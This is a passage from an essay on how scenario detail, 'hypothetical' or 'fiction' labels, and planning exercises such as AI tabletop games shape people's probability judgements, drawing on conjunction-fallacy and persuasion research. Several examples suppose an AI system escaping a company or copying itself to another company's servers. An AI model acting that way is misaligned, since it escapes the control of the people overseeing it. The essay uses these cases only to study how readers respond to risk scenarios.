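People can also misread "and", since a host who invites "friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only the people who are both. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with the clearer "bank tellers and are feminists" and found practically the same estimates. Rats make a similar error, which suggests that it does not depend on language, although their task was very different from forecasting diplomacy.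 In *The conjunction fallacy in rats* (González, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained rats to respond to sounds and to sounds combined with a light. When the researchers covered the bulb so that the rats could not tell whether it was lit, the rats behaved as if the combination was more likely.

### Asking for frequencies

The best-known remedy is to ask how many cases fit a description instead of asking for a probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher percentage for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When the questions asked instead how many of the 100 participants fit each description, 25% made this error. When students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55, the error rate fell to 11%. Counting people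 seems to help readers see that one group is part of the other.

This remedy works much less well when each person sees only one description. Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about the fallacy, ran joint experiments in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as arbiter and got mixed results. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the design with 1,032 Americans, each of whom estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. The study did not find the effect with James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, for whom the averages were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. Added detail therefore doesn't always raise estimates, even when it suits the character.

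Frequencies also don't reliably help people calculate the probability of two events together. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) gave people the figures they needed, as text or in various diagrams, and found no overall advantage for frequencies. Frequencies helped with one kind of tree diagram and hurt with a two-by-two table.

Statistical training, like frequency questions, helps only when people can compare the two statements. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 graduate students with several statistics courses to rate both statements about Linda, 36% rated the more detailed one as more probable, far fewer than among untrained students. But when people saw only one of the statements, trained and untrained people gave similar answers. Readers of a scenario usually see the story without the bare outcome beside it, so even experts may not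 think to compare the two.

### Rival explanations

Critics have complained that explaining the fallacy by how well a description fits is too vague. A more exact theory replaces fit with inductive confirmation, the degree to which evidence makes a claim more probable. Suppose 1% of people give music lessons, but 40% of people with a violin degree do. Learning that someone has the degree strongly confirms that they give music lessons. It doesn't confirm that they own an umbrella, even if 90% of people own one.

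Tentori and colleagues, in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (2013), used such cases to separate how probable an added detail is from how strongly the evidence supports it, which they call confirmation. People read that O. had a degree in violin performance, then chose whether it was most probable that O. was an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gave music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owned an umbrella. Of those who wrongly chose a statement with an added detail, 83% chose the music lessons, although people judged owning an umbrella more probable. By this theory, adding the invasion of Poland raised the forecasters' estimates because a break in relations would be evidence of an invasion, and an equally probable but unconnected event would have raised them less.

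Later work has weakened the case for this theory. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, had 80 people judge five cases, including Linda and the violinist, and rate how far the evidence supported each added detail. Between 33% and 44% made the error in each case, but in the cases with a description, people who saw stronger support for the added detail were not significantly more likely to make the error. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, point out that music lessons are also more relevant than an umbrella to a conversation about a violinist. In two experiments they made a detail relevant without changing its probability or the support for it, and more people made the error. This matters for fiction as well as forecasts, since readers assume that a writer included each detail for a reason.

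Some researchers think that people hold consistent beliefs but report them badly. In one version of this account, people imagine a few possible futures, count the hits, meaning those in which the event happens, and move their answer towards 50% because the sample is small. Suppose the estimate is (hits + 1)/(futures + 2). Someone who imagines ten futures, none with a break in relations, would answer 1/12, or about 8%. If imagining an invasion as well as a break is harder, they may manage only five futures, and with no hits they would answer 1/7, or about 14%, even though the added detail hasn't changed what they believe. But this account does not easily explain the violinist example, because it implies more errors with the likelier detail, the umbrella.

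People also make this error when forecasting real events. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a study in which 1,451 Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, judged the probability of individual state results, such as Joe Biden winning Ohio, and then of combinations, such as his winning Ohio and Missouri. Their answers reliably broke the conjunction rule. A model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory explained the results better than the account based on imagined samples. In that model, judging one event changes the state of mind in which a person judges the next.

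The cause may also differ between tasks. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characteristics but not about draws of poker chips. The size of the effect is hard to compare across studies because, according to *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024), many report only the percentage of people who made the error, not the probabilities they gave. The Istanbul experiment did report probabilities, but it is only one sample, and its estimates were so low that a difference of one step on the scale produced a large ratio.

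### How do we know this detail?

*Burdensome Details*, an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, applies the Istanbul result to predictions about technology. Yudkowsky argues that readers treat details as support for a story, even though each one is another claim that could be false. His example is an imagined future in which China refuses to join an arms control agreement and humanity descends into a war fought with nanotechnology. He says a reader should ask how the writer knows it would be China.

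Yudkowsky recommends adding up improbabilities instead of averaging them. He measures them in bits, where one bit means a chance of 1/2 and two bits 1/4. If one part of a story has an improbability of one bit and another has four, the whole has five, or a chance of 1/32. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, as in the ten-step example, and it too is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier parts have happened.

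Yudkowsky also proposes that the forecasters should have cut their estimate for the invasion and the break in relations by a factor of at least four. That seems too confident. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was 3.4 in Istanbul, but only about 1.6 for the oil question and 1.4 for the students' flood. We also can't tell from the experiment which group was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who saw the invasion overrated it, or those who judged the break alone didn't think of an invasion and so guessed too low. Yudkowsky allows for the second possibility when he suggests that they should have considered the different reasons relations might break down.

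Suppose a scenario has an AI system escape from a particular company in March 2029, after a particular engineer resigns. A sceptic who finds the resignation far-fetched can reasonably doubt the story, but that is little reason to doubt the wider risk. A writer could help both sceptics and readers whom the detail persuades by giving the probability of any AI escape beside the story, since people make fewer errors when they have to consider the general event and the detailed version together.

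### The story and its ending

Nobody in Istanbul asked the forecasters who had read about the invasion how likely a break in relations was for any reason. If they had answered 0.47% or more, their beliefs would have been consistent, and the story would have raised their credence in a break. If they had answered 0.14%, like the other group, the story would have become more believable without making a break seem any more likely. The published averages fit either possibility, so the experiment does not show that reading a detailed scenario makes people expect the kind of event it describes.

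One of the Linda experiments comes closer. Separate groups each rated the probability of one statement on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 3.3 for "Linda is a bank teller", 4.5 for the statement that she was a bank teller and a feminist, and 3.9 for the statement that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. The first and third statements mean the same thing, so mentioning feminism raised the rating of the broad claim even though people did not have to accept that Linda was a feminist. But "whether or not" may have sounded like a hint that she was, and a rise of 0.6 points on this scale can't be converted into a change in probability.

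## Push polls and short stories: does the label "hypothetical" or "fiction" protect readers?

Scenario writers often tell readers to treat a scenario as make-believe by calling a number hypothetical or a story fiction. The forecasters in Istanbul got no such label for the invasion of Poland. Researchers have tested both labels on voters, jurors and readers of short stories.

### Questions that begin with "if"

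A push poll is a phone call disguised as an opinion survey and made to spread a claim. Before the 2000 Republican primary in South Carolina, callers asked voters whether they would vote for John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child, which he had not. In Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), the marketing professor Baba Shiv explains that "if" protects callers, because they would have to defend an accusation but can dismiss the question as only hypothetical.

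The label "hypothetical" does little to protect listeners. In *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001) reported several experiments in which people answered purely hypothetical questions and then made a decision. The questions substantially affected the decisions, and people could not prevent this. According to Stanford GSB, questions like those in push polls reduced the share of participants who voted for the targeted candidate in one experiment. Thinking harder about a question increased its influence, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant. Interviews with some participants suggested that they were unaware of being swayed.

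This is awkward for scenario writers, who want people to think hard about relevant possibilities. But some of the influence may have been reasonable, because a voter might suspect that a pollster who asks about a bribe has heard of one, just as people may take an anchor as a hint.

*Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies of how hypothetical questions influence people. The first showed that people more easily recall the positive or negative knowledge a hypothetical question refers to, much as considering an anchor seems to bring to mind reasons in its favour. The other five studies covered voting, legal decisions and consumption. Questions had more influence when they matched what people already believed and when people thought about them more. They had less influence when people knew the questions could sway them, and after a delay.

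The legal studies recruited people waiting for jury service and asked them to imagine that lawyers were screening them for a criminal trial. Some answered questions suggesting that the defendant might belong to a gang. Medical News Today reported that these people were more likely to find him guilty, and recommended harsher sentences, than people whose questions did not mention a gang. The researchers told another group that lawyers had written the questions and that jurors should draw no conclusions from them. This group convicted less often and recommended shorter sentences.

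Accounts of the study differ on how well the caution worked. Medical News Today says it allowed people to correct for the question, while Stanford GSB says jurors were swayed even though the questionnaire told them not to draw conclusions. Both could be true if the caution removed only part of the effect, as warnings about anchors may do. *Hypothetically tweaking* (2011), a University of Alberta press release, reports that the gang question opened with "Hypothetically speaking". This label did not stop people from treating gang membership as a clue. An explanation of who had written the question, and what not to infer from it, seems to have helped.

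The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. *Priming with Hypothetical questions*, a set of notes on the paper on the GreaterWrong website, mentions samples of 99 and 250. An experiment with 99 people in two roughly equal groups has a good chance of detecting a difference in conviction rates only if the difference is about 28 percentage points or more, so small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

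News coverage also featured the answers to two different questions. In one group, 37% said that learning of a politician's conviction for taking a bribe would make them less likely to vote for that person. In another group, 83% said that learning a politician had refused a bribe would make them more likely to do so. A single voter could sensibly say yes to both questions, and the figures don't show whether either question changed anyone's opinion.

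People who recognise an attempt to influence them may still fail to resist it. In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) studied how asking people what they intend to do can change what they later do. People who saw such a question as an attempt to persuade them adjusted their behaviour only if they had enough mental capacity. A distracted reader may likewise notice the word "illustrative" in a scenario without adjusting for it.

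### Hypothetical events and real opinions

Much larger experiments found that people can vividly imagine a hypothetical event without changing their minds. *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2025) reports experiments with 988 and 3,050 Americans. Some participants read about disasters or successes that favoured one party, such as a stock market crash caused by lax Republican regulation, while others read scenarios in which nothing changed. The researchers told participants that the events were not real but could happen, then asked how they would describe their party affiliation if each event occurred.

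About 12% of party supporters imagined switching sides after scenarios that favoured the other party, compared with 5% after scenarios in which nothing changed. But participants' actual affiliation, measured at the end of the first experiment, had moved by only about a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, to connect the scenarios more closely to reality, participants were reminded of each event, told that some observers thought it could happen and asked how likely it was. Their actual affiliations still did not move.

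Party loyalty is unusually hard to change, however. The same researchers found that four postcards, along with phone calls and text messages, did not shift it either. Most people's views about AI in 2035 are probably less settled. The scenarios could also have made a market crash seem more likely without affecting anyone's loyalty. The experiments can't rule that out, because people judged the probability only of events in the scenarios they had read.

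Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, tested the label more directly. They repeated three well-known survey experiments with more than 4,000 Americans in each, and randomly told some participants that the situation was hypothetical. One experiment asked about support for a nuclear strike and gave the chance that a conventional attack would succeed as either 45% or 90%. People were more willing to use nuclear weapons when the conventional option looked worse, and calling the situation hypothetical did not significantly change this effect. Another experiment, on whether a politician's endorsement affected support for an immigration policy, compared "hypothetical" with "real" and again found no significant difference.

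The experiments show that people use the numbers in a scenario whether or not it carries the label. This is reasonable, since anyone deciding what to support in an imagined crisis has to accept its premises. But the experiments provide little evidence about what people believe afterwards. A person can reason from a 45% success rate for an hour and then return to their previous opinion of conventional weapons.

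Brutger and colleagues also found that adding background detail weakened the effects of the facts they varied, apparently because people remembered those facts less well. In the Istanbul experiment, by contrast, detail made the scenario more persuasive. A long scenario may therefore make its events seem more likely while making any particular probability easier to forget. If so, the probability would influence readers more in a one-page summary than in the full text.

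Labels may work better when they mark a contrast. *Construing hypotheticals* (2024) reports six preregistered studies in which 1,605 people chose whether to describe actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. People were more likely to describe more hypothetical actions by their purpose, but only when the study contrasted them with less hypothetical ones. Describing actions is very different from estimating risks, but readers may similarly overlook a label that covers every number in a document. They may be more likely to notice it if the writer calls one figure a placeholder and the next a real estimate.

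### The same story as fact and as fiction

People can answer a hypothetical question in seconds, but a story may hold their attention for an hour. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories change beliefs through transportation, a state of absorption that combines mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. In one story they used, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers then answered questions about the characters and about the world, including how much freedom psychiatric patients should have.

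In the first experiment, with 97 people, readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied. In the second, with 69 people, more absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. These results could mean that absorption persuades people, or that people are more easily absorbed by stories they already agree with. The fourth experiment, with 258 people, helped to separate these possibilities by giving some readers instructions that reduced their absorption. Those readers' beliefs also matched the story less closely.

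Green and Brock also varied whether they presented a story as fact or as fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed people were or to what they believed afterwards. Psychologists often cite this result, but the experiments were too small to settle the matter. Braddock and Dillard's (2016) meta-analysis of narrative persuasion found an average correlation of 0.17 between reading a story and holding the beliefs it favours, equivalent to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between readers and non-readers. If Green and Brock split 258 people evenly between the two labels, that is also about the smallest difference they had a good chance of detecting. They would probably have noticed if the word "fiction" had cancelled the whole effect of a typical story, but they could easily have missed it if the word had halved the effect. Braddock and Dillard's comparison of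 factual and fictional stories gave mixed results.

The label might also matter little because readers learn from "fiction" that this patient did not kill this girl, but not that such killings are rare. A true report of one murder is hardly better evidence of how common such murders are, so a sensible reader should learn little about their frequency from either version. If both groups come to think that malls are dangerous, they are making the mistake of generalising from one case, which the label doesn't correct.

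Readers also learn from parts of a story that may not be invented. A novelist can make up a murder in a real city and still describe the city accurately. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, note that fiction can change beliefs both through its central theme and through information that plays little part in the plot. Someone reading the novel about the minister's briefing might dismiss the 30% as invented and still come away believing that an AI system could copy itself to another company's servers. Whether that belief is correct depends on whether the novelist did the research.

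In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity, and those who were more absorbed in the story also found it more realistic. The correlation doesn't show which came first. If realism does help to absorb readers, careful research that makes an AI scenario more realistic may also make readers more likely to forget its label.

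### When the disclaimer fades first

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues studied how an American army film about the Battle of Britain affected soldiers' opinions. Some opinions had changed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people have a reason to doubt a message when they first meet it, but later remember the message better than the reason.

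Suppose a reader who puts the chance of an AI escape at 5% reads a convincing scenario. Their estimate would rise to 15% without a disclaimer, but only to 7% with a strong one at the end. Suppose also that after a month the scenario has lost half of its effect and the disclaimer all of its effect. The estimate would then have fallen to 10% for readers who saw no disclaimer and risen to 10% for those who saw one.

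The sleeper effect does not always appear. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that people who had received a reason to doubt a message became more persuaded over time when both the message and the reason had a strong effect at first. A small "illustrative" in a footnote probably has little effect on readers to begin with, so there is little to wear off and a sleeper effect is unlikely. The increase in persuasion was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after it. A writer with a strong disclaimer should therefore put it before the story.

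Fiction may create the effect without a separate disclaimer, because readers know from the start that the story is invented. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) gave people a story containing true or false claims about the world. The claims changed readers' beliefs, and the change was larger two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but regained their certainty over the same period. This is the most worrying result for people who write fictional scenarios, because it suggests that readers may come to hold an invented fact as confidently as a real one. However, the study tested factual claims in one story, not the probability of a future event.

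Other evidence suggests that such effects fade. The hypothetical questions in Moore and colleagues' studies lost influence with time, and people who had seen a professional recession forecast kept less than half of the resulting change in their beliefs after two weeks. These results would fit together if a question or a number mostly brings an idea briefly to mind, while a story gives readers something to remember. The effect of an illustrative probability would then fade sooner than the effect of the story around it. No experiment described here tracked both effects in the same readers.

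### Stories about the reader's own life

In a newer kind of scenario, the story is about the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help people write about how a policy risk would affect their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system uses the answers to write an opening, predict consequences and plan a plot, then suggests short continuations as participants write. They can accept or ignore each suggestion, so they know they are making the story up.

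The researchers ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the topic was a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups, one that read an expert-written story and one that used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured how close the risk felt, for example whether people could imagine it affecting them personally, and what they thought about the policy.

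The risks felt closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the expert-written stories, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. The last two differences are about as large as the average anchoring effect.

Attitudes to policy were less predictable. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the differences were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second was not statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the first experiment, the people who knew least about the subject changed their attitudes most. AI catastrophe was once as unfamiliar as satellite security, but heavy news coverage may be making people's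 views on it firmer too.

One specific detail, the 14-month wait, was the second most common theme both in participants' comments on what had worked and in their comments on what had not. Some thought the figure unrealistic, while others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved more in that experiment. People can evidently reject a detail, or even the scale of an event, and still be affected by the rest.

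The experiments did not measure credences, which can stay the same while a risk comes to feel closer. The researchers measured everything immediately after the writing and did not compare participants who had seen a label with those who had not. The results do show that people can be moved by a story without mistaking it for fact.

### What a label can be expected to do

None of these experiments tested how likely readers think an event is when its probability is labelled "illustrative". The closest evidence is about the word "hypothetical", and it suggests that a label alone does little to stop people from using the information it is attached to. "Illustrative" could work somewhat better because it describes the number itself, or worse because many people use the word for examples they consider typical.

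"Illustrative" also leaves out whether the number is a placeholder or a cautious guess, which is what readers most need to know. So does "a scenario, not a prediction." An author could instead write, "I chose 30% to make the multiplication easy, and would have used it whatever I thought of the risk." Like the caution given to the jurors, this tells readers where the number came from and what not to infer from it. It would probably not remove the influence entirely, but readers who are still swayed would at least have the information they need to correct for it.

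## Planning exercises: managers working through scenarios, and AI tabletop games

Unlike the forecasters in Istanbul, who read one account of events and answered straight away, managers who plan with scenarios spend hours on them, usually in groups and with several futures to compare. Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and companies became interested after it helped Royal Dutch Shell respond to the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it. Its supporters argue that thinking through several futures makes managers less sure of any single forecast. If they are right, a set of scenarios could broaden a reader's view of the future without making any one event seem too likely.

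### Confidence before and after

Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people past sales figures along with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle-ground scenario, and asked for a single best forecast. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports that the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but did not make the forecasts more accurate.

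Schoemaker's (1993) MBA students picked strategic issues they knew about, such as a company's profit margin or market share. Before and after working through scenarios, they gave a best estimate and a 90% range, meaning a low and a high value that they thought 90% likely to contain the true figure. Their ranges were wider the second time, as supporters of the method had hoped.

Scenarios that only make people less certain can still make extreme events seem much more likely to them. Suppose a student expects a market share of 15%, with a 90% range of 10% to 20%, which leaves a 5% chance of a share above 20%. If the range widens to 5% to 25%, and the student's beliefs follow a bell curve, that chance rises to about 21%, even though the best estimate is still 15%.

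In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants read no scenario, one or two, and then forecast quantities such as the world's population or the number of murders in Chicago over the next fifty years. Contrary to what Schoemaker's result suggested, people who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than people who had read none. People who read two contradictory scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

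These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found a rise in ratings of confidence. A forecaster who has just read why Chicago's murder rate might climb has a reason for her forecast and may feel surer of it, even if she now gives a wider range for the rate. Kuhn and Sniezek themselves distinguished confidence from uncertainty, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the figures.

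The participants also differed in how much they already knew. Schoemaker's students knew their subjects, so a scenario could remind them of something they had left out. Few psychology undergraduates have any view on Chicago's murder rate in fifty years, so a scenario may have been most of what they had to go on. Most readers of AI scenarios are probably closer to the undergraduates. Schoemaker also had no control group, so some of his students might have widened their ranges without the scenarios. No experiment has varied all of these things at once, so it is hard to say which matters most.

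Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy explains why scenarios widen the ranges people estimate, because vivid detail makes remote futures feel likely enough to include. The evidence for this is thin. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) reported that their own similar experiment did not reproduce his findings. In a reply to critics, Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that Schoemaker had never tested the explanation directly, and argued that no single study should settle the matter.

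### Freight experts and their poker chips

Most of these participants were students with nothing at stake. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on day-long workshops with people who had a stake in the answers, including owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The workshops took place at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency, each of which wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies invited the participants and told them that their views would inform real plans.

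A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each proposed investment, such as a highway or a rail line, and how confident they were. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. The experts read their scenario at home. At the workshop they watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region, and voted with poker chips. Each had 100 points to divide among investments that would be useful in that future, and one to three vetoes for wasteful ones. They then answered the same questions again. After lunch the groups explained their votes to each other, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

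At the port, 288 of 404 judgements (71%) changed after the experts had worked through a single scenario. Some were changes of recommendation and others only changes of confidence. The changes tended to favour investments that suited the group's scenario. For investments the group had voted useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% across all investments. For those it had voted wasteful, 69% went against the investment, compared with 53% overall.

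Average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 81.1% before the workshop to 81.4% after the experts had heard about all the scenarios, although seven in ten individual judgements had changed. As in the experiments on advice, the average hid these changes, because some experts had become surer and others less sure. Phadnis and colleagues found the same pattern at the state transport department, where 55% of judgements changed but the overall spread of confidence did not.

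Experts who were certain beforehand changed their minds least. At the port, 37% of their judgements changed after one scenario, about half the average rate. Part of the gap comes from the scale, since someone already certain that a rail line should go ahead cannot become more favourable to it. The result also fits evidence that anchors have more influence on people who would accept a wide range of answers.

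Working through several scenarios did change what kind of plan the experts wanted. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after it, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. People who expect the future to vary more have good reason to keep their options open, so this shift may show the scenarios' effect on the experts' beliefs better than their confidence ratings do.

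The study's workshops had no control group, so some of the changes in opinion may be mere inconsistency. The researchers also compared experts' later opinions with the same experts' votes on which investments were useful. An expert who thought of a new reason to build a port terminal would have shown it in both the vote and the later opinion, whatever the scenario had contributed.

The researchers also never asked the experts how likely they thought their scenario was. Experts may have backed the rail line because their assigned scenario now seemed more probable, or because the discussion had revealed a use for the line that would exist in many futures. The second reason would reflect learning, but the first would be hard to defend, because scenarios were assigned at random and the assignment is no evidence that a scenario will happen.

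### Imagining an outcome

Psychologists have found that picturing an event, or explaining why it might happen, makes it seem more likely, which would be a simpler explanation for the first possibility. In Carroll (1978), people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning, though neither group had received any information about the candidates.

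Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments that followed and proposed that the effect occurs because explaining why Carter might win requires a person to assume temporarily that he will. On this account, the assumption changes how the person sees the question, which evidence seems to matter, and what further evidence they look for, and these changes persist after the task. This process resembles the selective recall that may underlie anchoring, except that people start from an outcome instead of a number.

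How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Some read a list of familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read a list of vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the vague ones thought themselves less likely to. Somebody who tries and fails to picture how an AI system could disempower humanity may likewise end up less worried than before. A detailed scenario describes how it could happen, so readers don't have to imagine it unaided.

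In a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), residents of an American city who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as residents who had only heard about its benefits. Gregory and Duran (2001), in *Scenarios and Acceptance of Forecasts*, reviewed such work to advise forecasters whose clients don't believe them. They recommended concrete examples, events linked by cause and effect, and a story that involves the client. They meant this advice for forecasts that the forecaster already had good reason to believe, but the same methods would work equally well for a forecast that nobody has checked, so a persuasive scenario is poor evidence that its author's probabilities are right.

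### Adding a rival scenario

If imagining one outcome makes it seem more likely, imagining another should reduce that effect. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked some people to explain one possible outcome of an event and others to explain two, and asked how likely the outcomes were. Those who explained two were less biased. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, because any plausible alternative seemed to prompt people to consider still more possibilities. The alternative's plausibility mattered, so a rival scenario included only to be dismissed probably won't help.

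This is the best argument for publishing AI scenarios in sets. After an hour on a story in which an AI system escapes, a reader could spend another hour on one in which developers catch the problem early, which would make the first story seem less inevitable. The freight workshops did something similar after lunch.

This works only if readers take both scenarios seriously, and sometimes they don't. Goodwin and colleagues asked 68 business students in Turkey to forecast demand for mobile phones and tablets from 20 weeks of past figures. The figures moved at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students who saw only the figures made forecasts that were off from 125 by 17 units on average. Students who also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario were off by 23 or 24, depending on how strongly the scenarios were worded. Forecasting software was off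 by 11.

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario agreed with the latest demand figure. If demand had just risen, they used the optimistic scenario to explain the rise and discounted the pessimistic one. The scenarios did not reduce their overconfidence either. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much demand varied. Readers of a balanced pair of AI scenarios might likewise believe whichever one matches the latest news.

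Adding an opposing scenario to moderate people's expectations can also make them more extreme. In two experiments described in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. They were judging what would follow from the scenario, not how likely it was. So a reader who sees a utopian AI future next to a disastrous one might think the disaster less likely but expect it to be worse if it happened.

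The number of scenarios in a set can also suggest how likely each one is. According to *Scenario planning*, a post on LessWrong, some guidelines call for scenarios that are about equally likely, so chances of 25%, 35% and 40% would be acceptable but 1%, 10% and 89% would not. Readers who know this convention could reasonably infer that each of three scenarios has about a one-in-three chance. Readers who don't know it may do the same, since Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people tend to spread probabilities too evenly across a list of possibilities.

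Suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and then sees three scenarios, one of them catastrophic. If the reader treats the set as advice that the chance is 33% and moves a fifth of the way toward that figure, their estimate roughly doubles to 11%, even though the scenarios came with no probabilities. Writers can prevent this misunderstanding by stating that the scenarios are not equally likely.

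### "Plausible" and "probable"

Scenario planners often call their stories plausible, not probable, so that people will stop arguing about likelihood and consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word has this effect. They recruited 264 British and other English-speaking graduates online. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces that affect monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and average UK house prices, along with the latest figures (2,989 deaths and £264,244), and then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. The researchers asked some participants for "probable" values, others for "plausible" values and the rest for "surprising" ones.

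For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged about £76,000 among people asked for probable values, £91,000 among those asked for plausible ones and £193,000 among those asked for surprising ones. The difference between the probable and plausible gaps was only just significant, and only because the researchers had predicted its direction. For deaths, the surprising gap was again by far the widest, and the plausible and probable gaps did not differ significantly.

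So "plausible" may push people slightly further than "probable", but far less than scenario planners assume. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, particularly for deaths, where a few people gave enormous figures. A questionnaire at the end gave similar results. People who had been thinking about surprises took both "likely" and "plausible" to mean roughly "unsurprising", while the other participants distinguished the two somewhat better.

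Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that "plausible" and "probable" both lead people to think about what has happened before, which is a problem for planners who want to stretch people's thinking. AI scenario writers face a different problem, because readers may take "a plausible story" as a claim about probability. Someone who objects to the word "probable" will often accept "plausible" and then remember the story as likely. According to the commentary *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, the plausibility of a scenario's story is likely to make people overconfident about its main features.

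### Dice, rulings and briefings in AI games

Several groups have turned AI scenarios into tabletop games, in which players take the parts of companies and governments and a facilitator works out the consequences of their decisions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes Intelligence Rising, in which teams compete to develop more powerful AI while dealing with each other's policies. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, runs an exercise in which some players are politicians and company leaders and someone plays the AI systems. RAND, an American policy institute, runs exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). Players act as senior US officials in a crisis, then return to the present to discuss what the government should do now. RAND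 has used this "Day After" format since the 1990s.

Probabilities enter such games in several ways, most visibly through dice. Suppose a team tries to steal a rival's AI model, and the facilitator decides that the theft will succeed on a roll of 1 to 4 on a ten-sided die. The facilitator has given everyone an illustrative probability of 40%, chosen quickly to keep the game moving. If the theft succeeds, the players spend the next hour dealing with the results and explaining to each other how it happened. Koehler's review suggests that this would make a real theft seem more likely.

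A facilitator's ruling in a tabletop game hides how likely the facilitator thought the outcome was. When a team proposes a treaty and the facilitator announces that China has refused to sign, the game continues as if the chance of a signature were zero, and players can't tell whether the facilitator thought it was 5% or 45%. Players can dispute a stated probability such as 4 in 10, but a ruling sounds like a fact.

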